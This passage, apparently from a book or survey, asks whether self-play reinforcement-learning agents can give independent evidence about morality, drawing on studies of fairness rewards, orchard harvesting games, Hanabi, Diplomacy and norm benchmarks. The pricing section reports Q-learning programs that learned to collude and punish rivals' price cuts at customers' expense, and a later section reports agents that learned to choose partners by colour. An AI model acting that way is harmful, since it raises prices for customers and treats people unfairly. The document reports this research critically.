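Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, built fairness in through logarithms. If $V_j$ is agent $j$'s expected total reward, each agent $i$ tries to maximise the expected value of

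$$\log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j\neq i} \log V_j$$

In this formula $\alpha$ stands for altruism. A logarithm grows more slowly as its input gets larger, so an extra apple counts for more if it goes to an agent with few apples. If $\alpha = 1$ and two agents have ten apples between them, an equal split scores $\log 5 + \log 5 \approx 3.22$, and a split of nine to one scores $\log 9 + \log 1 \approx 2.20$. A plain sum would give both splits a score of 10.

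Xu and colleagues trained groups of seven agents in Cleanup. By the end of training, the group ate about 120 apples per episode with the logarithmic objective, compared with about 40 when every agent tried to maximise the plain sum. They also report the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. It was low with the logarithmic objective and close to 0.8 with the plain sum, where only two of the seven agents learned to harvest.

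The low inequality is expected because the reward favoured equal outcomes and the index measures how equal they are. The fair group's higher apple count is more interesting, but it doesn't show that fairness is better than maximising the total. The agents rewarded for the plain sum could have scored higher on their own objective by doing what the fair group did, but they failed to learn this. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent credited for every apple could not easily tell its own contribution from everyone else's.

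The logarithm also makes the zero point important. By Xu and colleagues' formula, mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an equilibrium when

$$\alpha \ge \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

where $T$ is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation and $S$ for being exploited. Adding 1 to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 makes the threshold about 0.29. Adding 10 instead makes it about 0.55. A selfish agent's best choices would be the same in both games, but an agent with $\alpha = 0.4$ could sustain cooperation only in the first.

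Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a formula in which a single number controls the kind of fairness. When an agent weighs itself and one other equally, it is

$$u = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

An equal split of ten apples between two agents scores 5 at every value of $\rho$. At $\rho = 1$, the utilitarian case, a nine-to-one split also scores 5. At $\rho = -1$ the nine-to-one split scores 1.8, and as $\rho$ falls further its score approaches 1, the worse-off agent's share. Adjusting $\rho$ to improve training therefore also changes the moral theory in the reward.

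### Paying agents only in apples

Rewarding each agent with one point per apple, and nothing for anyone else's apples, avoids all of these formulas. It also leaves the outcome more open, since agents with resource rewards have learned to reciprocate, extort or attack their rivals, depending on the environment and how they learned. If they agree with people, we at least know that nobody wrote the answer into the reward. Their agreement is therefore a better candidate for independent evidence than that of agents with moral rewards, but a resource reward still carries assumptions that bear on ethics.

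One assumption is that each agent has separate interests. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma received the sum of their payoffs, mutual cooperation would give each of them 6, a single defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating would always be better, so there would be no dilemma. The agents' selfishness is thus a design choice, not a result of training. Hughes and colleagues defend separate rewards by arguing that a shared one would presuppose the altruism they want to explain. That is a good reason if the question is how selfish agents come to cooperate, but we cannot learn from such agents whether an individual's own interests should have priority in the first place.

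Adding up rewards over time is another assumption. Suppose an agent can strip a tree for ten apples now, or take one apple at every step for ever. If each step's reward counts for $\gamma$ times the previous step's, the second plan is worth

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ values picking one apple per step forever at $1/(1-\gamma)$ apples now. This is 100 apples at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 5 at $\gamma = 0.8$. If stripping the tree would yield between 5 and 100 apples at once, the agent preserves the tree in the first case and strips it in the second. Programmers often choose $\gamma$ to make learning stable, but it also determines how much the future matters to the agent, which is a moral question when other agents will need the tree.

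A simple sum also makes the tenth apple worth as much as the first, so it leaves out the difference between a snack and a meal that prevents starvation. If the agents can hurt each other, the designers must also decide how much food offsets an injury. In Hughes and colleagues' games, the designers set the fine to take away as much reward as 50 apples give.

Giving every agent one point per apple also treats an apple as equally good for everyone. Mohamed and colleagues tested the alternative by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup. Those two ate about as many apples as the others but earned about twice the reward. Whether the agents shared fairly therefore depends on whether we think apples or reward should be equal.

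The designer's most serious assumption is about who counts morally. Suppose the designer adds rabbits to the orchard as moving scenery, with no reward of their own. Kicking one doesn't lower an agent's reward, however badly it would hurt a real rabbit. Adding altruism doesn't help, because a utilitarian agent would add up only the rewards that exist. Letting rewards evolve or drawing them at random wouldn't help either, unless the rabbits also received them. If rabbits made the apples grow, the agents might learn to leave the rabbits alone, but only to protect their apples. If the agents never learned this, that wouldn't be evidence that rabbits don't matter, because the designer left the rabbits' interests out before training began.

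## What observers add when they measure and name behaviour

A training run produces a log of movements, beam shots and rewards, without labels such as "fair" or "violent". To conclude from this log that "the agents learned to share", researchers have to reduce it to a few numbers, decide which runs to report and choose a word for what happened. Human moral beliefs can influence any of these steps, even if the environment and the reward contained none.

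### Four numbers for one orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of twelve agents to collect apples. Apples grow back much as they do in Harvest, so a patch never recovers once all its apples are taken. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. As in Leibo and colleagues' experiment, firing the beam earns no reward in itself.

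Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe how such a group is doing, so they use four. For $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps, let $R^i$ be agent $i$'s total reward, $t^i$ the average step at which it collects an apple, and $I^i_t$ a marker that is 1 while it is out of the game and 0 otherwise. Then total reward $U$, equality $E$, sustainability $S$ and peace $P$ are

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lvert R^i - R^j\rvert}{2N\sum_i R^i}$$

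$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i\sum_t I^i_t\right]}{T}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value. Each formula expresses a familiar moral concern, and a group can score well on each while doing something that people with that concern would dislike.

| Measure | Moral concern | A group that also scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Overall welfare | One agent eats nearly everything |
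| Equality | Fair distribution | All agents are equally poor |
| Sustainability | Leaving something for later | All agents wait, then strip the orchard at the end |
| Peace | Absence of violence | One agent guards the trees so fiercely that nobody comes near |

Equality is 1 when all agents have the same amount, 0.6 when two agents split ten apples nine to one, and 1/12 when one agent out of twelve has everything. Sustainability is the average time at which agents eat. In an episode of 1,000 steps, steady harvesting scores about 500, and eating everything in the first 200 steps scores about 100, but eating everything in the last 100 steps would score about 950. Peace is the average number of agents still in the game, so a shot at a thief lowers it as much as a shot at a victim.

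During training, the four numbers moved in different directions. At first the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. As they got better at finding apples, they stripped the orchard, and after roughly 900 episodes the harvest fell to less than half of what random movement had produced. From about episode 1,500, total reward and sustainability recovered and slightly passed their original levels, while peace steadily fell. The agents had learned to shoot each other, so fewer were eating at once and the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

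Perolat and colleagues named the three phases "naïvety", "tragedy" and "maturity". Someone who cared most about peace might have called the last phase "war". The recorded behaviour would be the same under either name, and the formulas used to measure it don't determine how to weigh apples collected against shots fired.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the apples there healthy and collected more than the other agents, which stripped the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues call this territory "privatized", which makes the outcome sound like an argument for private property. An observer with different politics could say that the only armed agent lived well while eleven unarmed agents went short.

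### Thirty runs and one video

Training runs with identical settings can end differently, because they start from different random parameters. Suppose that a recognisable norm, such as sharing apples, appears in 10% of runs, and that this figure would be the same whether or not sharing is morally right. The probability that researchers see it at least once in 30 runs is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

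If researchers publish a video of the run in which the agents shared, we learn almost nothing about morality from it, because they would very probably have had such a video in any case. A report that the norm appeared in 3 of 30 runs would be far more useful, since it would show that this world usually produces something else.

Tuning the environment until the agents "cooperate" has the same effect and is harder to notice. If each new setting has a 10% chance of producing cooperation, the researcher has the same 96% chance of finding one that works within 30 attempts. That setting may then produce cooperation every time anyone runs it. Other laboratories can repeat the experiment and get the same result, which guards against a lucky run, but they may not learn that 25 other settings led to theft.

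Observers who use several measures have more chances to find a result they like. If a run has a 10% chance of looking good by luck on each of four unrelated measures, it has a 34% chance of looking good on at least one. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by fixing the measures, the number of runs and the stopping point in advance, and by reporting every run.

### When cooperation is called collusion

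An economics study of pricing programs is a good example of careful selection and shows how much the name given to a behaviour matters. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two competing firms. A Q-learning program set each firm's price, choosing one of 15 prices in every round. Each program remembered only the previous round's prices, was rewarded with its own firm's profit, and could not communicate with its rival.

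They measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across all the combinations, so the result does not depend on a single run or setting.

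High prices alone would not prove that the programs had learned to collude, because programs that have learned badly can also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study that referred to collusion even among programs with no memory, which could not have punished a rival for undercutting. To check their own programs, they forced one to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded.

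The other program retaliated. When both had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced a firm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory made only slightly more than competitive profits, which supports the view that punishment kept prices up. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the profit gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

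For the firms, this is a social dilemma in which undercutting is the selfish choice. The programs' behaviour fits equally well into two vocabularies:

| What the program does | In a social dilemma | In competition policy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price high | Cooperates | Colludes |
| Cuts its price | Defects | Competes |
| Cuts its price after a rival has done so | Punishes a defector | Enforces a cartel |
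| Raises its price again | Forgives | Restores the cartel |

In their paper about collusion, Calvano and colleagues also use the language of cooperation, writing of a "cheater" and of how the programs "restart cooperation". If the programs had been harvesting apples instead of setting prices, many readers would have admired them for learning to reciprocate and forgive. When one firm had higher costs, it got a disproportionate share of the gains, which a generous observer might have called solidarity.

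We call the firms' behaviour collusion because we take customers' interests into account. Customers pay the higher prices, and in a simple market like this one they lose more than the firms gain, because some of them stop buying altogether. But like the rabbits in the orchard, customers have no rewards of their own in the simulation, which represents them only by a formula for how much people buy at each price. Perolat and colleagues' formula for total reward, applied to the two firms, would therefore give the cartel a very high score.

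People also disagree about what to call the behaviour when real customers are involved. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports that defenders of pricing algorithms say they make markets more efficient. The defenders cite some evidence that landlords who use the algorithms respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. So calling a pattern of prices "efficient" or "collusive" requires a judgement about who gains and who loses, which the firms' rewards don't provide.

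### Choosing partners by appearance

Learning agents can also arrive at behaviour that most people condemn. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) let agents choose their partners for a social dilemma. The agents could judge a potential partner by the qualities that mattered for the task, or by an easily visible feature that only correlated with them. After training in a biased population, every type of agent tested relied substantially on the visible feature, though agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, did so less. Agents trained in less biased populations also discriminated less.

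Suppose 80% of green agents and 60% of yellow agents are reliable. An agent that must choose between a green agent and a yellow one, and looks only at colour, does best by always picking green. In 12% of these choices, it rejects a reliable yellow agent for an unreliable green one, and it never picks a yellow agent, however reliable. Finding out more about each candidate would be fairer and earn more, but that strategy is harder to learn.

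Researchers describe this result as a bias the agents picked up and look for ways to reduce it; nobody takes it as evidence that discrimination is right. That's sensible, but it makes it harder to treat agents' sharing as evidence that sharing is right, because the discriminating agents also learned from reward, with no human text to copy. If observers call the conduct they approve of "moral" and everything else "bias" or "collusion", the agents will seem to agree with human morality whatever they do.

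Researchers could make the procedure fairer by writing down in advance which behaviour will count as evidence for a moral view and which will count against it. They could also give outside judges a plain description of each run, including its effects on everyone involved, without saying whether it concerned apples or prices. If the judges changed their verdicts after hearing the story, the researchers would know that the verdicts depended partly on the story.

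### What would count as a moral judgement

Even a well-chosen word for agents' behaviour doesn't show that they judge anything. Testing whether their verdicts match ours wouldn't help us identify independent moral judges. If only agents that agree with people qualify, their agreement is guaranteed and so isn't independent evidence. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises existing evaluations of language models for focusing mainly on whether verdicts match.

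A better test would look at how an agent uses a rule, whatever the rule is. It might ask whether the agent:

- punishes offences against others at a cost to itself;
- extends the rule to cases it has not met before;
- treats a harmful act differently from a broken convention;
- gives up or changes the rule for a reason.

None of these four behaviours alone proves that an agent reasons morally. A person can punish out of spite, and a thermostat applies its rule to every new temperature. An agent that did all four would still be a much stronger candidate for a moral reasoner than one that only leaves apples on a tree.

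Agents have punished others at a loss to themselves, but usually because designers gave them the motive, as Tang and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues did. The agents that shot others in Perolat and colleagues' study were given no such motive, and they lost time by aiming. But each was removing a competitor for the apples, not enforcing anything on behalf of a third party.

The distinction between harm and convention comes from research on children. Many young children say hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking out of turn would be fine with permission. The equivalent test in the orchard would be to switch off all punishment and see whether the agents still avoid hurting each other but drop their pointless taboos.

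Agents rewarded only for their own apples could hardly pass a test of whether they distinguish harm from convention. If training continued, they would return to any previously forbidden act that earned them apples, whether or not it was harmful. If training had stopped, they would probably keep following both the rules against harm and the conventional rules, because their policies were fixed. A designer could make them pass by subtracting points for harm to others, but they would then distinguish harm from convention only because the designer had already done so.

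### Tests with norms written in advance

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar rule and apply it in new situations. It puts a newcomer into a small simulated community, such as a café or a post office, with a hidden norm. The newcomer has its own errands to run, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks the norm. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new errands without breaking the norm, in the same place and then in a different one.

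Li and colleagues wrote all 50 norms themselves and made them arbitrary, which prevents language models from simply recalling a rule from human text. Some norms put a marked zone off limits, and others require people to queue in a zigzag or sit down in a certain order. The table shows how often the newcomer finished its errands without violating a norm.

| Newcomer | Familiar place | New place |
|---|---|---|
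| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Agent trained from scratch, simpler network | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent trained from scratch, image network | 12.7% | 2.0% |

The best human performance on each norm averaged 88%, which overstates how well people did overall because it excludes everyone else's attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% in the familiar place when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was identifying the norm.

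The last two rows matter most because only those agents learned without human text. Li and colleagues trained a separate agent for each norm over a million steps, but the agents almost never applied their norms in a new place. The simpler network completed every errand when there were no penalties for violations and collisions, so the errands themselves were not the problem. These were standard learners, and a better method might do much more. For now, though, the systems that can extend an unfamiliar rule are those trained on an enormous amount of text about how people behave.

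The language models also made poor use of evidence. They corrected their beliefs mostly after their own violations, less after seeing someone else's, and hardly at all after watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without penalty. It revised the belief only after it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

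The newcomer does revise a rule in response to evidence, but the evidence is about what the community punishes. A newcomer could not correctly object that the zigzag queue was pointless, or that a seating rule was unfair to one group, because the norms have no reasons behind them and a program hands out the sanctions. So a perfect score on NormGym would show skill at learning local customs. A moral judge needs that skill, but a bigot who follows local customs has it too.

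The norms in *MoralityGym* do concern harm. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 small worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing others. The researchers specify the norms and rank them. In one of their examples, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards three people, or push one bystander in front of it. With two norms, the score for a policy is

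$$M = \frac{200\,M_1 + M_2}{201}$$

where $M_1$ is how well it follows the higher-ranked norm and $M_2$ how well it follows the other. The norm against personal harm gives 0 for pushing and 1 otherwise. The norm of minimising harm gives 1 minus a fifth for each death. The scores work out as follows:

| Action | Deaths | "No personal harm" ranked first | "Minimise harm" ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
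| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Pushing is almost the worst possible action under one ranking and the best available action under the other. Philosophers have argued for decades about which ranking to choose, and someone has to choose one before the benchmark can score any agent.

Rosen and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent to reach a goal square, with no reward for sparing anyone. In 12 of the 14 comparisons they report, it scored worse than an agent that moved at random. In the classic lever problem, for example, it scored 0.037 and the random agent scored 0.297, probably because it headed straight for the goal while the random agent sometimes bumped into the lever. Agents that lost reward for each moral violation scored best in every comparison, and one scored 0.935 in the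 lever problem.

The difference came from the reward, as it did with Tennant and colleagues' moral agents. Rosen and colleagues built MoralityGym to check whether a training method can instil a chosen ranking, and it is useful for that, but it cannot test whether an agent would have come up with that ranking by itself.

### An agent that could change its own values

Michele Campolo starts from the same complaint in *Free agents* (2023), that an agent that perfectly follows the rule "Do not harm any human" relies on its designer's understanding of good and bad and has none of its own. Campolo proposes a different design, which comes closest to meeting the last of the four tests.

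A free agent begins with a model of the world and an evaluation, which gives each possible state of the world a number. The designer chooses the initial numbers, and at first the agent moves towards states with higher numbers. It also has a private workspace where it can perform "mental actions", such as storing, comparing and changing information. It learns to combine these into reasoning because reasoning helps it get what it values. Crucially, the agent can then apply its reasoning to the evaluation and change the numbers. Campolo compares this to a philosopher who studies ethics, changes her mind about what is valuable and begins to act differently.

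If such an agent concluded that stripping a tree was wrong because it left others hungry, and then stopped doing it without any threat of punishment, it would have revised a rule for a reason. That would be far better evidence of moral judgement than anything in the experiments on reciprocity. But Campolo lists properties and offers no working program, and the step from reasoning to new values is the least developed part. One suggested mechanism detects conflicts between the agent's actions and its beliefs about value, then changes its habits to fit the beliefs. A designer would have to build in this mechanism but wouldn't have to choose the beliefs.

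Campolo expects that a free agent would never learn to reason in a world so simple that reasoning brings no advantage, and most simulated orchards may well be that simple. Campolo suggests prompting moral thinking by teaching the agent about the ethical literature or starting from a language model. Either might work. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by a moral and political philosopher, calls today's language models "preternaturally capable" at a certain kind of normative reasoning. But both routes bring back the human text that self-play was supposed to remove. Campolo's own example of Alfred shows why that matters for independence. Alfred grows up in a cult that censors every outside idea and shapes how he reasons. He can reason about his values, but few people would call his conclusions independent.

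Commenters on the proposal raised two further objections. One was that assigning numbers to states of the world, rather than to acts, already favours consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. An agent built this way might never seriously consider that breaking a promise could be wrong even when it does no harm.

The other objection was that the initial evaluation is central. Humans may reach similar moral conclusions because they start with similar feelings, including empathy. A society of intelligent sociopaths might reason just as well without ever coming to care about each other. Campolo expects some convergence between agents with different starting points, but admits not knowing how much or under what conditions. Researchers could test this by giving free agents very different initial evaluations and checking whether their values converge as they reason.

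## Varying the designers' choices and comparing separate runs

Designers can test whether they built a norm into a simulation by changing the simulation and training new agents. If agents in a simulated orchard still share apples after the designer changes how fast apples grow, what earns reward and how the agents learn, then no single one of those settings explains the sharing. This is the best reply to the objection that self-play agents only repeat their designers' beliefs, and researchers have tried parts of it. The simplest version changes only the random numbers that training starts from. Researchers then pair agents from separate training runs to see whether they learned compatible behaviour, a test called cross-play.

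### Strangers at the card table

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of the team's limited hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number, and the partner can also infer more from the choice of hint.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with a standard self-play method, using four network designs with three random starts each. The agents scored an average of 23.97 points with their own training partners but only 2.52 with agents from the other runs, although all twelve had played the same game for the same reward.

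The agents had invented private codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Either code works if both players use it, and the rules favour neither. A researcher who watched a single run would have seen a stable and very successful practice, with no sign that it was arbitrary. Norms that look moral also need to be compared across runs. When one of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups punished everyone who didn't plant blue berries, only a comparison with other groups could show that the colour was an accident.

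### Relabelling what makes no difference

Hu and colleagues' remedy is a training method called Other-Play, which they introduce with a game about levers. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by ordinary self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but because those nine are interchangeable, separate runs settle on different ones. Strangers who choose among the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do far better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

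Other-Play finds this lever by looking for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their expected total reward, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game's rules and rewards unchanged. Ordinary self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play draws a relabelling $\phi$ at random for each training game and applies it to one partner, so that "pull lever four" might become "pull lever seven". A plan that depends on an arbitrary label then fails during training, and the agent drops it.

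In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours separately for each player. A code such as "red means discard your first card" stops working, because the partner may see the red cards as blue. Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with agents from other runs |
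|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The results partly carried over to people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

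Other-Play does not remove every arbitrary code. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, and shuffling the colours cannot disrupt this code. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with the partners they had trained with but 17.36 with unfamiliar ones.

The same idea could filter out some unfair norms. The green and yellow agents divide a cake worth 10, with greens demanding 7 and yellows 3. If training shuffled the colours separately for each agent, they could no longer use colour to settle who gets more. Sometimes both would see themselves as green, demand 7 and get nothing, and sometimes both would see themselves as yellow, demand 3 and leave 4 unclaimed. Their average payoff would fall from 5 to 3.25, while agents who always demanded half would still get 5.

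However, an agent trained this way would not provide independent evidence for treating the colours alike. Ignoring differences that don't affect the payoffs is close to a principle of impartiality, and the designer built it into the training method. The designer also wrote the payoffs, which determine what counts as a difference. If green agents need more food, swapping the colours changes the game, so agents trained with Other-Play can still treat the colours differently.

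### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players write their moves in secret, and all the moves happen at once. Dislodging an enemy often takes a neighbour's support, and the neighbour's support order must match the attacker's move exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so allies have to guess each other's intentions.

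In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy through self-play, without data from human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after an adjustment for luck. They then tested agents in the seven-player game by putting one agent at a table with six copies of another. If all were equally good, each would score about 14.3%.

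| One agent | Six opponents | The one agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games, then used self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did even worse than DORA as the outsider, so weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's result. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that each group had settled into its own equilibrium, with its own expectations about who attacks and who supports, so an outsider who plays well by other expectations does badly. With only two runs of DORA to compare, this remains an interpretation, but it fits the theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, each position has a unique value that separate runs can converge on.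 With more players, alliances become possible and a unique value is no longer guaranteed, even though Diplomacy's seven players still compete for a fixed prize.

This is a discouraging precedent for using self-play as moral evidence. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human corner sequences in Go, but DORA, left free to work out how to deal with six other players, arrived at practices that fitted neither people's nor those of a DORA agent from a separate run. The agent that did well among human-like players had started from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) also ties the learning to human play. Relying on human play is sensible for building a good partner, but it gives up the independence that makes self-play interesting as a source of moral evidence.

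### One designer behind every run

Suppose cross-play had gone the other way, and agents from fifty runs had all learned to share apples. The orchard's design could explain their agreement, though chance could not. Every run had the same trees, beam and reward, so if the designer's choices made sharing more rewarding, they did so in all fifty runs. Adding more runs with the same design would not rule out this explanation.

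We learn more about the designer's influence when runs disagree than when they agree. If half the groups in the same orchard share and half fight, the environment allowed both outcomes and the designer dictated neither.

A good cross-play score also doesn't show that agents behave well. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that always defect each earn 1 point per round whether they trained together or apart, so by this measure they are perfectly compatible. Anyone using cross-play to study norms would have to compare what the agents punish and permit as well as their scores.

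A stricter test varies the program as well as the random start. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for a cooperative game called Yokai, changing the type of network, the learning-rate schedule and other details. They trained eight agents with each version and discarded eleven versions whose agents played badly even with their training partners. Agents from the other eleven scored 4.89 when paired with agents they had not trained with from the same version, and 4.85 when paired with agents from a different version.

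This is good evidence that such coding details mattered little, at least for competent agents in this one game. But one team wrote every version, and all of them used the same rules, reward and training principle. Wolski and colleagues say the ideal test would have several independent parties build the agents from scratch, but they consider this too expensive. Even independent programmers would test only the learning method if they all received the same game.

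### Drawing social preferences at random

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied something closer to morality. Instead of choosing how much agents care about each other, Baker drew it at random for every episode. Agent $i$ learned from the reward

$$r'_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $r_j$ is what agent $j$ earned in the game and the weights $T_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each agent. The program first divided the agents into random groups, then drew random weights within each group. Agents saw only a blurred version of these weights, and some saw them more clearly than others.

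In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner −2. An agent that puts weight $s$ on its partner's payoff and $1 - s$ on its own gets 2 for answering cooperation with cooperation and $4 - 6s$ for answering it with defection. When $s$ exceeds 1/3, the agent does better to cooperate whatever its partner does. Baker's sampling rule gives an agent a weight above 1/3 about three-eighths of the time. Agents therefore often met both partners who had a reason to cooperate and partners who didn't, and could not be sure which they were facing, so it was useful to watch what the partner did and respond in kind.

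Baker then tested the agents with all the social preferences removed. Agents that had trained selfishly from the start always defected. Agents from the randomised training cooperated with each other, and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In groups of three, some also learned to treat a newcomer according to how it had treated others. Reciprocity never appeared when agents trained with fully shared rewards inside each group and no uncertainty.

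Baker's result depends less on a tuned number than Hughes and colleagues' result with inequality penalties, because Baker did not fix the amount of altruism. But Baker did choose the range of weights, which were all zero or positive, so no agent gained from another's loss. Baker calls the sampling choices "rather arbitrary" and reports that later including negative weights made reputation emerge "much more stably". This is an anecdote without published numbers, but it suggests that the reciprocity did not depend on excluding negative weights.

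The same training also led two agents to gang up on a third. In a world called Oasis, three agents needed food to survive, but there was only enough for two. The randomised agents died less often overall than selfish ones, but up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, because the other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from the food. Baker counts this as progress in forming teams. If stability across random preferences made a norm credible, ganging up on the third agent would have some credibility too.

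### Letting rewards evolve

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved the social part of each agent's reward. An agent's total reward was the apples it collected plus the output of a small neural network that took all five players' recent earnings as input. The network could in principle evolve to reward generosity, envy or indifference. Its settings mutated, and successful versions replaced unsuccessful ones in a population of 50. The agents played Cleanup and Harvest, the river and orchard games from Hughes and colleagues' study.

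The outcome depended on how selection worked:

- With randomly chosen partners and selection for an agent's own earnings, the networks evolved selfishly. Groups did no better in Cleanup than agents without such networks, who ended up with nothing.
- When the program matched cooperative agents with each other, the groups earned a great deal in both games.
- When all five players shared one network, and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most in total, groups did equally well with random partners.

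Wang and colleagues did not write altruism into the reward, but they chose conditions that favored it. Selecting networks for the group's total gives altruism an advantage from the start, much as rewarding agents for that total would. Matching cooperators with one another, which also helped fair agents in Skyrms's bargaining model, requires a definition of cooperation. In Cleanup, the program measured cooperation by time spent cleaning. In Harvest, it ranked agents as more cooperative the less they earned compared with the others.

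The evolved preferences also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' earnings rewarding, while Harvest seemed to require a more complicated mixture of positive and negative reactions. Evolution fitted the preferences to each game, which is useful for engineers but gives little support to any one preference as a general moral principle.

### Generated worlds and rival teams

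All of these studies still used a few games that people picked. A program could instead generate thousands of worlds, randomly varying the food supply, group sizes, game length and means of punishment. Researchers could then report how often each norm appears.

Such a percentage would depend heavily on how the program draws its worlds. For example, full cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma needed a probability $w$ of at least 1/2 that the game continues after each round. If the program picks $w$ evenly between 0 and 1, half of the worlds can sustain cooperation. If it instead picks the average length of the game evenly between 1 and 100 rounds, about 99% can, because $w = 1/2$ corresponds to an average of only two rounds. Both methods sound neutral, and neither reflects a moral opinion.

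Reporting in which worlds a norm appears is therefore safer than reporting how often it appears. For example, "Cooperation can be stable when games last two rounds or more on average" is true under both ways of sampling worlds. This kind of reporting would also show which features a norm depends on, so people could ask whether those features matter morally.

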